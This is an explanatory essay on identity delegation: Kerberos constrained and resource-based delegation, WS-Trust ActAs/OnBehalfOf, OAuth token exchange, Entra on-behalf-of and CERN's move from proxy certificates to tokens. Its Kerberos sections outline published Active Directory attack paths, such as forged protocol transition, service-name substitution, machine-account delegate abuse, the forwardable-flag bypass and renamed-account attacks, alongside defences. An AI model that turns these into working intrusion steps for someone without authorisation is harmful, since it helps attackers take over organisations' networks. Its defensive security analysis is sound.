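All three methods are forms of online delegation, unlike the grid's proxy certificates. A Kerberos service accepts only tickets encrypted with its own secret key. The web server does not have the database's key, so it has to go back to the KDC for a ticket to each new service it uses.

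In Windows 2000, the KDC received a request that looked as if it came from Ana and issued the ticket. Since 2003, the web server has had to identify itself as well, so the KDC can tell which service is requesting a ticket, for which user and for which target. This lets it refuse requests and keep a record of them. The Windows log entry for ticket requests has a field called "Transited Services", which holds the chain of delegating services. An investigator can therefore look for the web server's requests in the logs of the domain controllers, the machines that run the KDC, even if an intruder has erased the logs on the web server.

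Administrators can also cancel a permission in one place. If the database's owner removes the web server from the list, the KDC will refuse its next request. Tickets the web server already has will still work until they expire, because the database checks them without asking the KDC.

The 2005 specification also uses the KDC to protect overnight jobs. Ana could obtain a postdated ticket in the evening for a job that starts at 3 a.m. The job must present the ticket to the KDC after the start time to make it valid, and the KDC can refuse if someone has reported it stolen. Long jobs can use renewable tickets, which the KDC can check against a list of stolen tickets each time it extends them.

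But the KDC handles only ticket requests. Its log can show that the web server obtained a ticket to the database in Ana's name at 3:02 a.m. The company has to check the database's records to find out whether the server then read one sales figure or copied the whole table.

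## How constrained delegation became an attack path

Microsoft designed constrained delegation so that an intruder who took over a web server could act for its users only at listed services. From 2017 on, security researchers published several ways around such limits. Some depended on a careless setting, but others worked on networks with Microsoft's default settings.

### Users who never logged in

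Protocol transition relies on a server's claim that it has authenticated a user. In *Delegate to the Top*, a 2017 Black Hat Asia paper, Hart pointed out that an intruder who controls the server can make this claim falsely. The intruder can then act at the permitted targets as almost anyone in the company, including people who have never logged in to the server. Without protocol transition, the intruder can act only as users whose credentials the server still holds from earlier logins.

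The damage depends on which services are listed as targets. According to Hart, many respected vendors told customers to turn on protocol transition, sometimes with the directory service on a domain controller as a target. The directory contains every account in the domain, so an intruder who reached it as an administrator could take over the whole network.

This behaviour remains by design, because the KDC still cannot check the server's claim. Companies can only keep the list of targets short and exempt their most powerful accounts from delegation.

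### One key for many services

Each entry on the web server's list combines a type of service with a machine, so an administrator could reasonably expect to confine the server to the database software on one computer. Hart explained that this limit did not hold because the service's name is in the unencrypted part of the ticket, and the receiving service checks only that its own key decrypts the rest. If two services share a key, someone can change the name on a ticket for one and use it for the other. NetSPI's *CVE-2020-17049*, an article by a security testing company, credits Alberto Solino with first describing such substitutions.

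Forshaw (2021) of Google's Project Zero explains that services on one Windows machine usually share the key of the computer's account. An intruder could therefore turn permission to use a minor service into permission to administer the machine. Sometimes the intruder doesn't have to change the service name, because web pages and PowerShell remoting, which lets administrators run commands on a distant computer, both use "HTTP".

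The unencrypted name had done little harm in ordinary Kerberos, because a user could ask the KDC for a ticket to any service anyway. It became a weakness when Microsoft used the name to limit what a server could reach. The ticket format has stayed the same. Hart advised companies to run the database under its own account, with its own key, so that a ticket for the database would be useless elsewhere. Administrators have to set this up for each service, and those who keep the usual computer account grant more access than they listed.

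### The right to appoint a delegate

Resource-based delegation stored the list of permitted delegates on the target's account, so domain administrators were no longer the only people who could change it. The database server could edit its own list, and so could anyone with edit rights over its account. Companies had given such rights to people who set up or repaired computers, and those people could now appoint a delegate that could act on those computers as almost any user.

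An attacker also needed an account to appoint, one whose key they knew. By default, Active Directory let any user create up to ten computer accounts, even without owning a computer. If Ben, an ordinary employee, had edit rights over the database server's account, he could create a computer account, appoint it as a delegate and take over the server.

SpecterOps' *Another Word on Delegation* (2018) described this as a long-sought way to turn edit rights over a computer's account into control of the computer. Shamir presented the wider research in *Wagging the dog* in January 2019, including a way for an ordinary user to take full control of any Windows 10 machine in a domain under default settings. An attacker who had already taken over a domain could also use the delegation list to leave a backdoor.

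The flag that restricted protocol transition gave no protection under resource-based delegation. Schroeder (2019) explains in *A Case Study in Wagging the Dog* that a server without permission for protocol transition received a non-forwardable ticket. The KDC rejected that ticket under the older form of delegation but accepted it under the resource-based form.

Microsoft declined to issue a security update for Shamir's findings and promised better documentation instead. Two later updates dealt with parts of the problem:

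- In December 2020, Microsoft fixed a gap in how resource-based delegation treated Protected Users, a group whose members no service should be able to impersonate through delegation. The fix, for a flaw listed as CVE-2020-16996 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, made the KDC apply the same logic to both forms of constrained delegation. It became the default on 9 March 2021, though administrators could switch it off. Protocol transition still works with resource-based delegation, unless the same service also has an older-style list that forbids it.
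- In November 2021, Microsoft addressed CVE-2021-42291, which let people who created or owned computer accounts set security-sensitive attributes on them. By default, the update only logs such changes. A Microsoft notice reposted by PUPUWEB had planned default enforcement for no sooner than April 2023, but instructions revised that December left it to administrators to turn enforcement on.

### A flag that the service could change

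The KDC turns off a ticket's forwardable flag if the user's account is marked as sensitive or belongs to Protected Users. It does the same when a server that lacks permission for protocol transition asks for a ticket in a user's name. In both cases, it should then refuse to accept the ticket as evidence for delegation.

All three protections depended on a one-bit flag in the part of the ticket encrypted with the server's own key. A compromised web server could decrypt the ticket, turn the flag on and encrypt the ticket again. The KDC's signature on the user's groups did not cover the flag, so the KDC was relying on the server to preserve a restriction on itself. Microsoft's *Kerberos KDC Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* credits Jake Karnes of NetSPI with reporting the flaw, CVE-2020-17049. An attacker still needed control of a service that had permission to delegate, and the list of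 targets still applied.

Microsoft responded by having the KDC sign the tickets. The first version, released on 10 November 2020, caused problems within days. In *CVE-2020-17049*, a message to a Kerberos mailing list, Hebert (2020), an engineer at the software company Cloudera, reported that customers could no longer renew tickets, which broke long-running jobs. Microsoft issued a fix outside its usual schedule and listed scheduled tasks and server clusters among the things the first version could disrupt.

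A revised update followed on 8 December. During a transition period, KDCs signed new tickets but still accepted unsigned ones. Companies had to update every domain controller and wait at least a week for old tickets to expire before they could safely require signatures. Enforcement became mandatory on 13 July 2021, eight months after the first release. Since then, a server has been unable to change the flag undetected. Under the older form of delegation, this protects every user from a server that lacks permission for protocol transition, whereas the sensitive setting and Protected Users still cover only the accounts that someone has chosen to exempt.

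### Names that changed hands

Andrew Bartlett works on Samba, free software that can replace a Windows domain controller. In *The inside story on the dollar ticket attack*, he describes how he found a way for any user to become a domain administrator.

Active Directory gives every account a permanent identifier, but the KDC relied on names in some places. Computer account names normally end in a dollar sign, and the KDC also accepted them without it. Users who had created a computer account could rename it and drop the dollar sign. As a result, a user could hold a ticket under a name that the KDC later resolved to a domain controller. Combined with S4U2Self, this let the user take over the domain.

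Bartlett emphasises that the flaw arose from a change in who could name accounts, not from a programmer forgetting a check. Kerberos had treated names as proof of identity when only highly trusted administrators assigned them. Active Directory then let help-desk staff and ordinary users choose account names too, but parts of the system still trusted them.

In March 2021, Microsoft told him that the behaviour was by design and closed the case. It argued that many non-Windows devices read only the name in a ticket, so administrators should wait for old tickets to expire before reusing a name. Microsoft's developers were more receptive on the phone, and the two sides designed much of the solution together. Both sides released their updates on 9 November 2021.

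One update, for CVE-2021-42278, requires computer account names to end in a dollar sign when a user without administrator rights sets them. Microsoft's *KB5008102—Active Directory Security Accounts Manager hardening changes (CVE-2021-42278)* (2021) explains that Active Directory checks existing accounts only when such a user changes them. The other update, for CVE-2021-42287, adds the identity of the original requester to each ticket-granting ticket. The KDC can then check that a later ticket refers to the same account, whatever its current name.

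Charlie Clark and Ceri Coburn showed that an attack on these flaws worked reliably in any domain by default, according to the security company Semperis, although many security specialists had expected such attacks to depend on unreliable timing. Even so, Microsoft took eleven months to make the requester check mandatory. The Stack reported an original date of 12 July 2022, but Microsoft moved it to 11 October.

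Non-Windows services that read only the name remain at risk. The updated tickets include the permanent identifier in a more readable form, but Bartlett reported that only one Kerberos package, not yet released, could use it. Developers elsewhere resisted changing their software to compensate for Microsoft's bugs.

In March and April 2026, Microsoft patched two more Active Directory flaws involving names, KerberLoss and ResetNightmare. Laron, a researcher at Semperis, found them while studying invisible Unicode characters there. Tarre (2026), in *Microsoft patches two critical Active Directory flaws*, reports that an attacker could make two accounts or services appear to have the same name. According to Technology Decisions' *Semperis researchers discover Active Directory flaws*, the worst case was again control of the whole domain.

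### A forged request

Researchers at the security company Silverfort found another weakness in S4U2Self, CVE-2025-60704, which Microsoft patched on 11 November 2025. An attacker on the local network could force the request to use RC4, an outdated form of encryption, and then forge the user's identity (Kolsek, 2026, *Micropatches released for Windows Kerberos Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability (CVE-2025-60704)*).

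Kolsek's company demonstrated the flaw with a small web application that opened files with the rights of whoever was using it. When an ordinary user connected through a malicious intermediary, the request appeared to come from an administrator, and the application opened a secret file. The application had become a confused deputy, although the flaw was not in the application itself. Microsoft's update made Windows validate the request correctly. In July 2026, Kolsek's company released unofficial patches for Windows versions that no longer received Microsoft's updates.

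### Defences

A company can start by exempting its administrators from delegation, either by marking their accounts as sensitive or by adding them to the Protected Users group. But if Ana's account is exempt, the sales page can no longer fetch her figures from the database.

A server can impersonate computer accounts as well as those of human users. Silverfort's *Delegation Part Two* reports that companies often assume delegation puts only human users at risk. The consulting firm Crowe recommends the sensitive setting for domain controllers' accounts, but warns that adding computer or service accounts to Protected Users can stop them working properly.

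Setting the computer account quota to zero prevents ordinary users from creating an account to appoint as a delegate. Administrators can get a similar result by removing users' separate right to add workstations, as guidance from SpecterOps explains. Neither change stops attackers who have already taken over a suitable account.

A company that sets the quota to zero also needs another way to connect new computers. Many use a dedicated joining account, whose password the installation software gives to each new machine. Shelltrail's *Active Directory domain (join)own accounts revisited 2025* (2025) warns that this account owns every computer account it creates, so anyone who steals the password can appoint delegates for all those machines. Shelltrail, a security testing company, recommends transferring ownership to the domain administrators and explicitly blocking the joining account from editing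 the delegation list.

Shamir went further and advised companies that don't use resource-based delegation to block everyone from configuring it. For companies that do, Crowe suggests regularly taking inventory of delegation settings and setting an alert for any change to a list. Crowe also suggests searching the KDC's logs for delegation requests from machines that nobody set up to delegate, since such a request may be the first sign of an intruder.

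Crowe still considers resource-based delegation the safest form and recommends it for new systems, because each permission links one delegate to one target. Hart was less impressed, because a permitted delegate can reach every service that runs under the target's account and shares its key. Both points are correct, and the resource-based list is also easier for the target's owner to review.

### Evidence of misuse

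Published evidence on how often companies misconfigure delegation comes mostly from penetration testers, who rarely give counts. Hart wrote in 2017 that almost every enterprise used delegation and that "in many cases" the accounts trusted for it were misconfigured. *Kerberos Resource-Based Constrained Delegation* (Lewis, 2019) describes an assessment in which testers had ordinary access to a client's fully patched workstation. After other approaches failed, they used one of Shamir's attacks, which abused the feature for changing a profile picture. In 2025, Shelltrail joked that it compromised clients through their joining accounts "13 times out of 12". Companies that hire testers are not a random sample, and testers write up successes more often than failures.

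There is even less evidence of real attacks. Silverfort's *You win some, you CheckSum* states that CVE-2025-60704 affected thousands of companies, but this refers to companies that used delegation, not victims. Silverfort also sells products that monitor delegation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, according to GCVE (2025), but it made that assessment the day after the patch came out.

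Investigators could easily miss such attacks. When an intruder misuses delegation, the KDC issues a genuine ticket, and the request to the database appears to come from a permitted server acting for a real employee. Hart notes that before Windows 8 and Server 2012, the event logs gave no simple way to determine which users' accounts a server had used.

### Design, defaults and administrators

Microsoft's 2019 reply to Shamir treated safe delegation mainly as a matter of good configuration. Some of the evidence supports this. A company that had kept its target lists short, run each service under its own account, exempted its administrators and set the quota to zero would have avoided much of the damage Hart and Shamir described.

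Careful configuration could not have prevented every attack. Before November 2020, an administrator who marked every powerful account as sensitive was relying on a flag that a compromised server could change. Better target lists could not have corrected the KDC's mishandling of names or the missing check in CVE-2025-60704. These errors were in Microsoft's additions to Kerberos and in the way Active Directory worked with it, and they left Kerberos's basic exchange of tickets and keys intact.

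Neither explanation fits the right to appoint delegates well. It was sensible to let owners control access to their databases and to let staff connect their own computers. The danger came from combining the two, which could expose a company even if it had never used resource-based delegation. It was unreasonable to expect administrators to foresee this when Microsoft had documented the feature without fixing the defaults around it.

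A similar problem appeared in Windows Server 2025, in a new type of service account meant to replace older ones. According to Tenable (2025), Yuval Gordon of Akamai found a way to gain higher privileges through these accounts, and an attacker needed only certain directory permissions and one domain controller running Windows Server 2025.

By August 2025, Microsoft's guidance advised against letting ordinary users add computers to a domain, as Shelltrail reports. The default quota was still ten in July 2026, when researchers used it in an attack on Windows certificates described in The Hacker News' *Certighost Exploit Lets Low-Privileged Active Directory Users Impersonate a Domain Controller* (2026). The flaw was unrelated to delegation, but the attack also required a computer account, which an ordinary user could create.

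## ActAs, OnBehalfOf and OAuth token exchange, 2005 to 2020

Kerberos delegation suits services that trust the same KDC or closely linked ones. In the 2000s, companies wanted their programs to call programs at other companies, and many used SOAP, a standard for XML messages. The two companies rarely shared a login system, so a server at one could not check a ticket or password from the other.

A security token service gets around this by checking one credential and issuing another that the receiving company accepts. *WS-Trust 1.4* (Nadalin, Goodner and colleagues, 2012) specifies the messages for requesting such tokens. The tokens were often SAML assertions, which are signed XML statements about a user, such as who she is and how she logged in. The industry standards body OASIS published both standards, WS-Trust and SAML 2.0 (OASIS, 2005).

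Suppose Ana's employer runs a token service, and the storage server belongs to another company that accepts assertions from that token service. Ana logs in, receives an assertion about herself and sends it to the report service with her request. The report service then needs a token for the storage server.

### Asking for a token in somebody else's name

OASIS's *WS-Trust 1.3* (2007) has an OnBehalfOf element, which identifies the party for whom the requester wants a token. The element can contain that party's own token, a reference to a token, or an address for looking the party up. The requester can optionally add a signature made with the party's key. *Use-Case and Proposed Solution for i010*, a member's message to the standards committee, explains how Ana's key could sign the report service's own signature on the request. Without such a signature or a token from Ana, the token service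 must rely on the report service's claim that she is involved, as the KDC does in S4U2Self.

Another element, DelegateTo, let Ana's computer request a token about her and hand it to the report service. But a service could not request a token for itself that would let it act as somebody else. In *Issue 167*, Goodner proposed a new element, ActAs, that would let the report service request the token directly. Goodner thought that who made the request was the only difference between the two elements. This difference matters to Ana because her computer has to name the report service in a DelegateTo request but takes no part in an ActAs request.

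Goodner's examples use OnBehalfOf for a different case, in which a gateway between a client and the token service passes on the client's own request. The client, not the gateway, receives the secret key for using the token. A single request can contain both ActAs and OnBehalfOf if a gateway passes on the report service's request to act as Ana.

ActAs became part of version 1.4 in 2009. A simplified request looks like this:

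```
<RequestSecurityToken>
  <RequestType>Issue</RequestType>
  <AppliesTo>storage server</AppliesTo>
  <ActAs>Ana's SAML assertion</ActAs>
</RequestSecurityToken>
```

The exchange has four steps.

1. The report service signs the request with its own key and sends it to the token service.
2. The token service checks the signature and Ana's assertion, and decides whether the report service may act for her.
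3. It replies with a new signed assertion for the storage server. It can also include a secret key, encrypted for the report service, for proof of possession.
4. The report service sends the assertion to the storage server with its request for the file, and uses the key to show that the assertion is its own.

To use OnBehalfOf instead, the report service puts Ana's assertion in an element of that name. The steps are the same, but the new assertion has different contents. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Windows Identity Foundation (WIF), its programming library for such tokens, says that an OnBehalfOf token contains claims only about the original user. An ActAs token also identifies the requester, and the final recipient can inspect the whole chain. If the report service passes the job to the transfer service, and both follow Microsoft's interpretation, the storage server receives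 the following names.

| Who contacts the storage server | With OnBehalfOf | With ActAs |
|---|---|---|
| Report service | Ana | Ana, report service |
| Transfer service, for the report service | Ana | Ana, report service, transfer service |

OnBehalfOf therefore produces impersonation, and ActAs produces delegation in the sense that Jones and colleagues later gave the word.

Ana's assertion also has to be valid when a service presents it. The blog post *ActAs in WS-Trust 1.4* includes a sample request from January 2010 with an assertion that lasts one hour, which is too short for Ana's overnight job.

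### Different readings of the same words

The OASIS definitions separate ActAs from OnBehalfOf less clearly than Microsoft's distinction suggests. WS-Trust 1.4 requires an ActAs token to contain information about the person the requester wants to act as, but it does not specify where that information goes or whether the token must name the requester. Its definition of OnBehalfOf does not require the token service to omit the requester from the token.

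Developers filled these gaps in different ways. In version 2.5 of Apache CXF, an open-source package for web services, a token requested with OnBehalfOf named the report service as its subject and Ana only in an added attribute. Bernhardt objected in *A SAML Token requested OnBehalfOf should hide the actual requestor* that this layout was acceptable for ActAs but that an OnBehalfOf token should name only Ana. CXF's developers changed the layout in version 2.5.1. A storage server that took the user's name from the subject field would have attributed the same request to the report service before the update and to Ana after it.

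Apache CXF later tightened its rules on who could obtain either type of token by requiring operators to install a component that decided whether one party could act for another. The project supplied components for SAML assertions and user names.

Microsoft's explanations of OnBehalfOf also conflicted. Its blog post *Windows Identity Foundation (WIF)* states that the recipient of an OnBehalfOf token "has no clue about the original requestor", while the FAQ states that the original client is the only party the recipient knows about. WIF accepted only a full token inside OnBehalfOf, so it did not work with programs that sent a reference instead, as the standard allowed.

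A mistake in the standard caused a further incompatibility. OASIS's *WS-Trust 1.4 Errata 01* records that version 1.4 had placed ActAs in the XML namespace of version 1.3. Programs use the namespace to recognise an element, so software that followed the original text might not recognise ActAs in a message that used the corrected namespace.

The confusion persisted in July 2015, when members of the OAuth working group discussed a successor. Anthony Nadalin, an editor of WS-Trust, compared ActAs to protocol transition in Kerberos and called it impersonation. He compared OnBehalfOf to constrained delegation. John Bradley (2015) replied with links to Microsoft documentation that gave nearly the opposite account, and to documentation for JBoss, another vendor's software, that agreed with Microsoft's. He thought many developers had copied WIF. Brian Campbell, who had written a rival proposal, recalled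 an earlier meeting where several participants had "argued past one another for an hour or so".

These were experts, and at least one had helped write the disputed text. An ordinary developer could not have told from an element's name whether the storage server's log would include the report service.

### The SAML delegation condition

*SAML V2.0 Condition for Delegation Restriction Version 1.0* (Cantor, 2009) addressed a related problem. SAML assertions could already mention an intermediary, but this information was advisory, and software that didn't support delegation was likely to ignore it. A server might then accept a request from the transfer service as though Ana had logged in directly.

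Cantor's solution lists the delegates in a condition, a part of an assertion that the relying party has to process before using the assertion. The list runs from the oldest delegate to the newest. Each entry must identify the delegate and can include the time of the delegation and the method the delegate used to prove its identity to the issuer. For Ana's file, the list would contain the report service and then the transfer service.

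The storage server must evaluate the list, and it should refuse the assertion unless its policy allows every delegate on the list to act for Ana. If it cannot interpret the condition, it must refuse the assertion. Cantor accepted that delegation would therefore disrupt existing services until their operators changed their policies. Refusing is safer than ignoring unrecognised restrictions, as many programs did in early versions of Kerberos, but Ana's overnight report fails at any server that nobody has updated.

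The condition applies only to assertions that a token service or other issuer has changed to record the chain. If the report service passes on Ana's original assertion unchanged, which Cantor calls forwarding, the storage server has no sign of an intermediary. Cantor preferred going back to the issuer at each hop, so that the issuer could authenticate the new delegate and enforce its policy then. He left the messages for this to other standards, and WS-Trust was one candidate.

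*Delegation Rule*, from the SAML login software Shibboleth, shows how an operator could apply the condition. A rule can permit delegation in general, or require particular delegates, in any order or in order from the oldest or newest. The storage company could accept file requests that came through its approved transfer service and refuse those that came through anyone else.

Under an earlier proposal, the *SAML 2.0 Constrained Delegation Profile*, an assertion would have named the delegate, the key it had to use and the servers that could accept the assertion. S4U2Proxy also limits a delegate to a list of targets, but it keeps the list in a central directory, whereas the profile would have put it in the assertion.

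### Use and decline

Several large vendors supported these features, but there is no reliable count of the companies that used them. WIF, JBoss and Apache CXF all implemented ActAs or OnBehalfOf. Micro Focus' *Identity Delegation and Impersonation* follows Microsoft's interpretation of both. A Danish government profile of WS-Trust, published by digst.dk, requires ActAs whenever a service requests a token for a user. Support was never universal, because both elements were optional and a product could conform to WS-Trust without them.

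Jones and colleagues say WS-Trust needed a replacement because web development had changed. WS-Trust uses SOAP and XML, while developers had moved to REST, a simpler style of web request, and JSON, a more compact text format. OAuth was already popular for giving outside applications access to such services. Their protocol requires only an ordinary web client and a JSON reader, which nearly every programming environment has.

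Signatures made WS-Trust harder to use safely. Nadalin and colleagues warn that on an unprotected connection, the signature must cover every security-sensitive part of a message, along with a timestamp or similar value to stop replays. They add that following the standard does not guarantee security and that each deployment needs its own full analysis. All this was a lot of work for a team that wanted to connect two services.

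Tokens also worked less well across organisations than intended. Two token services can exchange tokens, but someone must first set up trust between them. Micro Focus' *WS-Trust Security Token Service* requires the calling program and the service it calls to be in the same domain, so a company could not have used it for Ana's file on another company's server.

Campbell added a more basic complaint in 2015, that nobody could hold up WS-Trust as a model of clarity.

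### Token exchange in OAuth

In a July 2014 draft of OAuth token exchange, Mike Jones and colleagues kept the terms On-Behalf-Of and Act-As and described their terminology as "intentionally parallel" to that of WS-Trust. A year later Justin Richer, another member of the working group, complained that the draft was a translation of WS-Trust into JWT and not really OAuth, partly because programs requesting tokens had to understand the tokens' format. Bradley suggested replacing the disputed names with clearer ones, but Jones expected new names to add to the confusion.

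RFC 8693, which Jones and colleagues published in January 2020, uses new names instead of ActAs and OnBehalfOf. The OAuth authorization server acts as the token service. A program sends it a *subject token*, which represents the person on whose behalf the program is making the request, and can add an *actor token*, which represents the party that will act. The program can also specify the server where it will use the issued token and the scope it is requesting.

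Ana's file takes two exchanges. She has logged in, and the report service has received a token for her.

1. The report service sends Ana's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It asks for a token to use at the transfer service.
2. The authorization server issues one that names Ana as the subject and the report service as the actor. The report service sends it to the transfer service with the job.
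3. The transfer service sends that token as the subject token, with its own as the actor token. It asks for permission to read one file at the storage server.
4. The authorization server issues the final token.

If the final token is a JWT, its main contents could be:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "storage-server",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "read-sales-totals",
  "act": {
    "sub": "transfer-service",
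    "act": {
      "sub": "report-service"
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss", "aud" and "sub" claims contain the issuer, the intended recipient and the subject. The outer level of the "act" claim identifies the current actor, here the transfer service, and each inner level identifies an earlier one. The newest delegate therefore comes first, whereas Cantor's list starts with the oldest.

Jones and colleagues also define a "may_act" claim, which controls who can become the actor. If Ana's original token contains "may_act" with the report service's name, the authorization server can check the name before the first exchange and refuse anyone else. To control the second hop the same way, the authorization server would have to put the transfer service's name in the token from step 2.

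The authorization server can issue a narrower token at each exchange, but Jones and colleagues place no requirements on the trust model, so the operator decides whether it does. The actor token is optional, and even when a program sends one, the server may issue a token that names only Ana. The server may also accept requests from programs that do not identify themselves, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone who steals a token could then trade it for others.

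A program can accidentally request more access than it needs, because a request that lists several scopes and several servers covers every combination of them. If the report service requests "read" and "write" at three servers, it is requesting six permissions, even if it needs to write at only one. It can avoid this by making separate requests.

### Why earlier actors do not count

Under RFC 8693, the storage server must base its access decision only on the final token's top-level claims and the current actor. The nested actors are for information only. The server can therefore refuse the transfer service, but it is not supposed to refuse the request because the report service was involved earlier.

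One likely reason is that the evidence is weaker for earlier actors. The authorization server has just dealt with the transfer service, but it copies the report service's name from an earlier token, and the services do not sign their own entries in the claim. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard does not define how to preserve or validate the path from one exchange to the next. An authorization server that left out the report service would still comply with the standard. If access depended on the full list, a missing name could allow a request that would otherwise be refused.

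The rule also saves file owners work. In the "speaks for" system, they had to write access lists that covered the whole chain, and an extra service in the chain could make a legitimate request fail. But the rule reverses Cantor's, under which the storage server should accept an assertion only if the server permits every delegate. With RFC 8693, a storage company that distrusts the report service has to stop it at the authorization server, when the report service or the next service in the chain asks for a token. If the two companies have different authorization servers, the storage company may have no control over that decision.

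Ana's company can still use the nested names in the morning to find out that the report service brought in the transfer service, provided that the authorization server recorded both correctly and the storage server kept the token or its contents. Later drafts are meant to make the claim more consistent. One of them, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), covers AI agents.

### Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow

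Microsoft had its own version of token exchange before RFC 8693 appeared. Entra ID, the login service for its business cloud products, offers an *on-behalf-of flow*, and a sample error message in the documentation dates from May 2017.

According to Microsoft, a service that receives a user's token sends it to Entra ID with the service's own identifier and a secret or certificate. Entra ID checks the token and the service's credentials, then issues a token for the next service. This serves the same purpose as RFC 8693, but the request uses an older OAuth message type and different field names, and it has no actor token, so software written for one must be adapted to work with the other.

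Entra ID is stricter in some respects. A service can exchange only a token that was meant for it, so the transfer service could not exchange one meant for Ana's mail server. The flow works only for human users, not for programs acting in their own right. It passes on the permissions a user has delegated, but not the user's roles.

But it records less of the chain. The sample token in the documentation identifies the user and one application, and has no "act" claim. If Ana's tokens followed this pattern, the token sent to the storage server would identify her and the transfer service but not the report service. The platform supports only bearer tokens. Despite the similar name, these tokens differ from the OnBehalfOf tokens that Microsoft described for WIF, which left out all intermediaries.

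Ana gives her consent at the start because the services behind the first one cannot ask her. A developer can combine the requests so that one screen shows the permissions for her application and for the service it calls. This is convenient, but she has to approve the later access before she knows whether the job will need it. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how the company has since adapted the flow for AI agents.

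An overnight job can stall even if the user consented in advance and the service has a refresh token. An administrator can require an extra login check, such as a code from the user's phone, for access to a particular server. Entra ID then returns an error, which the service has to pass back to the user's application so that the user can respond. If Ana is asleep when this happens, the report has to wait until she can complete the check.

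## Scientific computing replaces proxy certificates with tokens, 2017 to 2026

WLCG, which runs the computing grid for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, began looking for a replacement for proxy certificates in July 2017, although the certificates still worked and physicists depended on them. *Token Based Authorisation* (Balci, Short and colleagues) reports that the grid serves 12,000 physicists, has 147 sites in 42 countries and runs more than two million jobs a day. WLCG chose the kind of signed tokens that web companies use with OAuth. Its 2022 timeline called for users to stop needing certificates by March 2026, but some still needed them in August 2026.

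### Why physicists gave up certificates

The conference paper *WLCG transition from X.509 to tokens* lists users' difficulties first among the reasons for the change. New researchers were unfamiliar with certificates, and experienced ones kept having problems with them. Withers, Brown and colleagues (2019) explain in *SciTokens* that if a credential expires or carries the wrong rights, the job can't fetch its data or store its results. The scientist then has to find the cause, run the job again and wait.

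A stolen proxy could also do a lot of damage. Balci and colleagues point out that it gave access to all of an experiment's storage, and that some proxies lasted for days.

The software was also aging. GSI, the grid's security system, relied on the Globus Toolkit, later known as the Grid Community Toolkit. In *WLCG Token Transition Update*, Bockelman (2024) recalls that grid developers wanted to move away from GSI, as did the Globus developers who had originally promoted it. The developers of HTCondor, a widely used program for queuing and running jobs, planned to drop GSI in March 2023. The main code of VOMS, which recorded scientists' groups and roles, had no production release between April 2021 and July 2024. Nobody had adapted the VOMS administration program to newer versions of Linux.

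### What a token permits

A proxy certificate showed who was asking, and the site then looked up that person's or group's permissions. The new tokens contain the permission itself. Bockelman compares the two to a passport and a baseball ticket. A border officer uses a passport to establish who a traveller is and then decides whether to admit them, while a ticket entitles its holder to a particular seat and nobody at the gate asks for a name.

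Bockelman and others began developing such tokens in about 2018, in a project called SciTokens. WLCG published its own compatible specification, the WLCG Common JWT Profiles, on 25 September 2019. Suppose Ana, the physicist, has a job that reads simulation data from a laboratory's storage server. A simplified token for it could be:

```
{
  "iss": "experiment-token-issuer",
  "aud": "laboratory-storage",
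  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "storage.read:/simulations/A",
  "nbf": "03:00",
  "exp": "03:20"
}
```

The storage server checks the signature and confirms that it trusts the issuer. It then checks that it is the intended audience ("aud"), that the current time is between "not before" and "expires", and that the requested file is under /simulations/A. It doesn't need a local account for Ana. The token includes her identifier so that somebody can trace her actions later. The audience limit prevents a thief from using the token at another laboratory.

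The scope consists of an operation and, optionally, a path. Rucio (2024), the project that develops the data management software ATLAS and CMS use, assessed what could go wrong with each storage operation.

| Scope | What it permits | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| storage.read | reading files | leaked data, slower service |
| storage.stage | having files fetched from tape | slower service |
| storage.create | adding files | storage full of garbage, mass renaming of files |
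| storage.modify | changing and deleting files | lost data |

Other scopes cover starting, inspecting and cancelling jobs. A proxy could separate none of these operations, except through the crude "limited" setting.

In the original design, access tokens were short-lived because nobody could revoke them. WLCG (2020) lists a normal lifetime of 20 minutes and a maximum of six hours. Refresh tokens, which could be revoked, normally lasted ten days. Sites kept a copy of the issuer's public key for about six hours so they could keep checking tokens if the issuer went down. But if an attacker stole the issuer's private key, sites might accept forged tokens until their copies of the public key expired.

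### One job from submission to results

Withers and colleagues explain how HTCondor obtains the tokens for a job.

1. Ana submits the job from a machine at her university and lists the data it needs and where the results should go. The machine logs her in to the token server for that storage, which checks whether she may have the access she is asking for.
2. The token server issues a refresh token. The machine at her university stores it and does not send it with the job.
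3. When a distant cluster is ready to start the job, it asks her university's machine for an access token. That machine uses the refresh token to get a new one from the token server and sends it to the cluster over a secure connection.
4. The job shows the access token to the storage server and reads its data. If the token is about to expire, the cluster asks for another.
5. When the job has finished its calculations, it receives a different token, which allows it to write its results.

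An intruder on the cluster during the calculation would find a token for reading one set of data, but not the refresh token or anything that could overwrite the results. HTCondor can request a separate token for each run of a job and restrict it to one machine, or share a token among many jobs that need the same data. Sharing puts less load on the token server, but a stolen token then works in more places.

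In the first large test, 13 users of the Open Science Grid, an American network, made almost two million uploads with SciTokens over about a year, from more than two thousand servers at 60 sites. The machine that submitted the jobs also issued the tokens, so the test did not show whether a separate token server could handle the load.

This design ended the offline delegation that had made proxies so useful. With a proxy, Ana's job could sign a narrower certificate for a transfer service without contacting anybody, but only an issuer can sign these tokens. The job can give the transfer service a copy of its own token, with all the same rights, or the service can get a new one from the issuer through token exchange.

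### Keeping long jobs supplied

A two-day job needs many 20-minute tokens. *Transitioning GlideinWMS a multi domain distributed workload manager from GSI proxies* (2024) reports that the existing tools for sending jobs to sites did not automatically forward or renew tokens, so the developers had to change the software's design.

Bockelman warns scientists against putting an access token among a job's input files, because it will expire. He also warns against sending the refresh token with the job, because anyone who broke into the cluster would then get a much more powerful credential. He advises letting HTCondor manage the tokens instead.

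Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, built a system around this principle. According to *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication*, the laboratory keeps the valuable refresh tokens in a vault, and a small program fetches access tokens as HTCondor needs them. A separate service handles tokens for automated jobs, so experiments do not have to build their own.

Some users of the gravitational-wave experiment LIGO still depended on certificates when its fourth observing run started. The Morgridge Institute's *Token Transition Collabs* reports that LIGO asked the Open Science Grid to keep supporting certificates for data access until the run ended, then expected in June 2025.

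### From job submission to the 2024 data challenge

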